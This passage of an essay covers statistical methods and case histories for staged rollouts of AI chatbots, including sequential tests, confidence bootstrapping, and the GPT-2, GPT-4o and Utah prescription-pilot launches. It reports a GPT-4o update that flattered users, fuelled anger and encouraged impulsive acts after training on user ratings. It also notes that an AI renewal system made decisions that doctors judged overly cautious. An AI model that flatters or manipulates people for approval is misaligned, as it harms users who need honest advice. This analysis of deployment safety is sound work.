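Their rule assumes that a repair doesn't introduce a new fault, which is hard to guarantee for a retrained language model. The rule also gives a system several chances to pass. If a system fails exactly once in 1,000 demands and repairs don't improve it, it would clear one of the first three hurdles about 2% of the time instead of 1%.

Sequential tests like those the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s avoid this. The company calculates how probable its record would be at the highest acceptable failure rate and at a lower rate, say a tenth of it. The chatbot passes once the record is twenty times as probable at the lower rate. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, that takes about 333,000 conversations if there are no incidents, and about 256,000 more for each incident. The company can check after every conversation, and a chatbot whose failure rate is at or above the limit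 still has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. With no incidents, the test takes about 11% more conversations than the rule of three. For the worst harms, the company will want to pause at the first incident and use the count only to decide when to resume.

Monitoring is still needed after a pass. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the prompts, the model, its tools and its refusal policy can drift after release, and recommends a running test that raises an alarm when a safety score departs from its usual level.

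A conversation should also count as evidence only once any harm from it has had time to surface. If harm takes three weeks to surface, only the first week of a four-week stage provides usable evidence. That week contains a quarter of the stage's conversations if traffic is steady, but only a fifteenth if traffic doubles every week. A fast-growing launch can therefore have a clean record mainly because most of its conversations are too recent for harm to have surfaced.

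### Confidence bootstrapping

After a stage with no safety problems, the company has to decide how large the next one may be. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes a method for self-driving vehicles called "confidence bootstrapping". A little initial confidence in the vehicles' safety justifies a small amount of driving, and if that goes well, the added confidence justifies more.

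The assessor begins with a probability that the system has no dangerous faults. She then uses Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case formula for possibly fault-free software, given earlier, to find how much more the system can operate while the risk of an incident stays below a limit. That amount is a fixed multiple of the clean operation so far. The table applies their multiples to the chatbot, with a limit of 5% per stage. The last column assumes that every stage is as large as the method allows.

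| Prior belief in no dangerous faults | Next stage allowed after 1,000 clean conversations | Stages needed to get from 1,000 to a million |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 40 | 177 |
| 50% | 200 | 38 |
| 82% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 92% | 5,000 | 4 |

The 5% limit applies to each stage separately. Over all ten stages in the third row, the risk of at least one incident can be almost 18%, which is the assessor's original doubt. If that doubt is justified, bootstrapping gives the company a chance to find out before most people are exposed, but it doesn't remove the doubt in advance.

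The allowance is an amount of use, so a growing service exhausts it quickly. If the company has had 10,000 clean conversations a week for four weeks, the allowance in the third row is 40,000 more. They would last another four weeks at the same traffic but less than three days at 100,000 a week. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a manufacturer quadruples production after five years. The period for which it can be confident of safe operation drops from 7.2 years to 4.5, and takes three years to recover.

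The method assumes that the system and its use stay the same and that past operation is a fair sample of future operation. A single incident removes all the confidence gained. Bishop and colleagues note that a single test vehicle can't sample all the regions where a fleet will drive. They think a few heavy trucks in a mine meet these conditions much better than cars sold to the public. For complex systems, they suggest starting from a belief that the failure rate is very low instead of zero, which works almost as well for a short time. If the assessor believes the chatbot's rate is at most 0.1 per million, the first 100,000 conversations add only about one percentage point to the risk.

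The requirement that use stay unchanged conflicts with the advice to introduce new kinds of users in stages. The company can let an existing group grow according to the table, but it has to start a new count when it admits teenagers or opens public posts. Earlier stages can shorten that count only if the company can defend the claim that the new use is no worse than the old.

### What staged releases have shown

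In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in February to 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI feared people would use the model for propaganda or spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits. In August, OpenAI said that findings from its research partners or misuse of the third model could still change its plan for the largest.

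By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. People could download the models and run them privately, so OpenAI's detection rate was unknown and probably low. The partners' experiments were more informative. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, so the last release seemed to add little risk. Another partner showed that extremists could adapt the models to write propaganda. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual process but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

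OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o better shows what a small user test can miss. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the pre-launch tests generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the users' response over the testers' concerns.

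The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger trial would hardly have helped. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had also begun using such ratings to train the model. People often like flattery, so the training probably increased the flattery that the trial rewarded. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted to focusing "too much on short-term feedback". It has since said it will let doubts like those of its expert testers block a launch, even when user tests look good.

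OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Use had shifted towards conversations in which flattery does the most damage, without any new market or launch.

### Launches by state and by age

In Utah, the company Doctronic runs a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), a doctor reviews the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach a pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Fortune (2026) instead reports that the first step covers 250 renewals for each category of medication, which would be a much stronger test for rarely prescribed drugs. The system can't renew controlled substances, and Doctronic left out all injectable drugs at first.

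In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder said the company chose Utah because it had the "most mature AI sandbox", a scheme that relaxes rules for trials, and because its officials liked data and collaboration. These are good reasons to start in Utah, but they don't make its patients representative of patients in other states.

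After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found weaknesses under adversarial use. Even 1,250 patients without a serious incident would leave an upper bound of 0.24% on the rate of serious incidents. Doctronic's founders hope to serve tens of thousands of patients in the first year, and at that upper bound, 20,000 patients would have 48 serious incidents.

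In the first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. The published figure rises to 97% if either of two doctors agreed, but second doctors reviewed only cases where the first had wanted more information, so their reviews could only raise the figure. Doctors called 31% of the system's decisions not to renew overly cautious, and Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. If it does, the cautious version's record will be weaker evidence about the new version.

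Age and law determined the order of another launch. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18, to give them extra protection. If it isn't confident of someone's age, OpenAI defaults to the safer version. Users in the European Union waited some weeks longer "to account for regional requirements". According to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), an executive said in December 2025 that she expected an "adult mode" in early 2026. Introducing the protection before the riskier feature makes sense. But neither OpenAI nor Doctronic said it had chosen the order to learn how safety differs between groups.

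### Objections to staging

Early users are rarely typical. People who volunteer for a trial are probably more confident with technology and more forgiving than those who come later. The company can reduce this problem by inviting a random sample from the new market and recording which classes their conversations fall into. It still can't learn much about people who decline, so it should treat them as a new group when they arrive.

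Attackers may wait until the service is large enough to be worth attacking. The usual forecast multiplies a failure rate by the expected traffic, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) warns that this doesn't model adaptive or adversarial behaviour. A clean early stage is therefore weak evidence about attacks, and paying skilled people to attack the chatbot only partly makes up for that. The company also needs to be able to withdraw the chatbot quickly. If copying doubles the number of successful attacks every two hours, they increase eightfold in six hours and about 4,000-fold in a day, so OpenAI's 24-hour rollback would have been too slow.

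Some markets are too small to reach the numbers in the first table. A service with 10,000 conversations a month needs two and a half years to reach 300,000. The company can partly make up for this by pooling data from similar markets or by testing whatever kept the old record clean, such as a filter. In a small market, people can also read every conversation. At two minutes each, 10,000 conversations a month take about 11 hours of reading a day, which is work for two or three people. Reading them all lets the company find incidents and help the people affected, though it doesn't prove that the failure rate is low.

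The hardest objection to answer is that the first users bear a risk that benefits later users. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show that this risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety claim is wrong. Strigini (2025) illustrates this with invented figures for airliners. If 90% of newly certified models crash at most once in ten million flights, but 10% crash once in a hundred, an early passenger accepts a risk of about one in 1,000. Finding mistakes in the safety argument would help that passenger much more than proving an even lower crash rate for the good models, which would hardly change the risk.

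Suppose the company is 90% sure that its chatbot causes one incident per million conversations, but sees a 10% chance that it causes 1,000. The expected rate for the first users is then about 101 incidents per million, roughly a hundred times the advertised rate. The company should tell them this before they agree to take part, and it shouldn't choose them because they are unlikely to complain.

A staged rollout can protect its first users better than those who come later. Utah's first patients may be the safest in the pilot, because a doctor approves every renewal before it is issued. The risk increases for later patients, as doctors move to checking renewals afterwards and then to checking only a sample. Despite these staged checks, Utah's medical licensing board, which learned of the pilot only after it had started, called in April for its immediate suspension.

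Delaying a rollout can also harm people. Doctronic's co-founder says that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributes about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting prescriptions. These are the company's figures, and they don't show that its system saves lives. Utah's officials said they did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because the pilot measures most of them in later phases.

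Suppose the chatbot prevents 20 serious harms per million conversations if it is as safe as the company thinks, and the new market would have a million conversations a month. Allowing for the 10% chance that the chatbot is dangerous, a staged rollout that delays the launch by three months would leave an average of about 54 harms unprevented. An immediate launch would cause an average of about 100 harms if the company took a month to notice the danger and withdraw the chatbot, so staging is better. If the company could do so within a week, an immediate launch would cause only about 25, and the delay would do more harm than it prevented.
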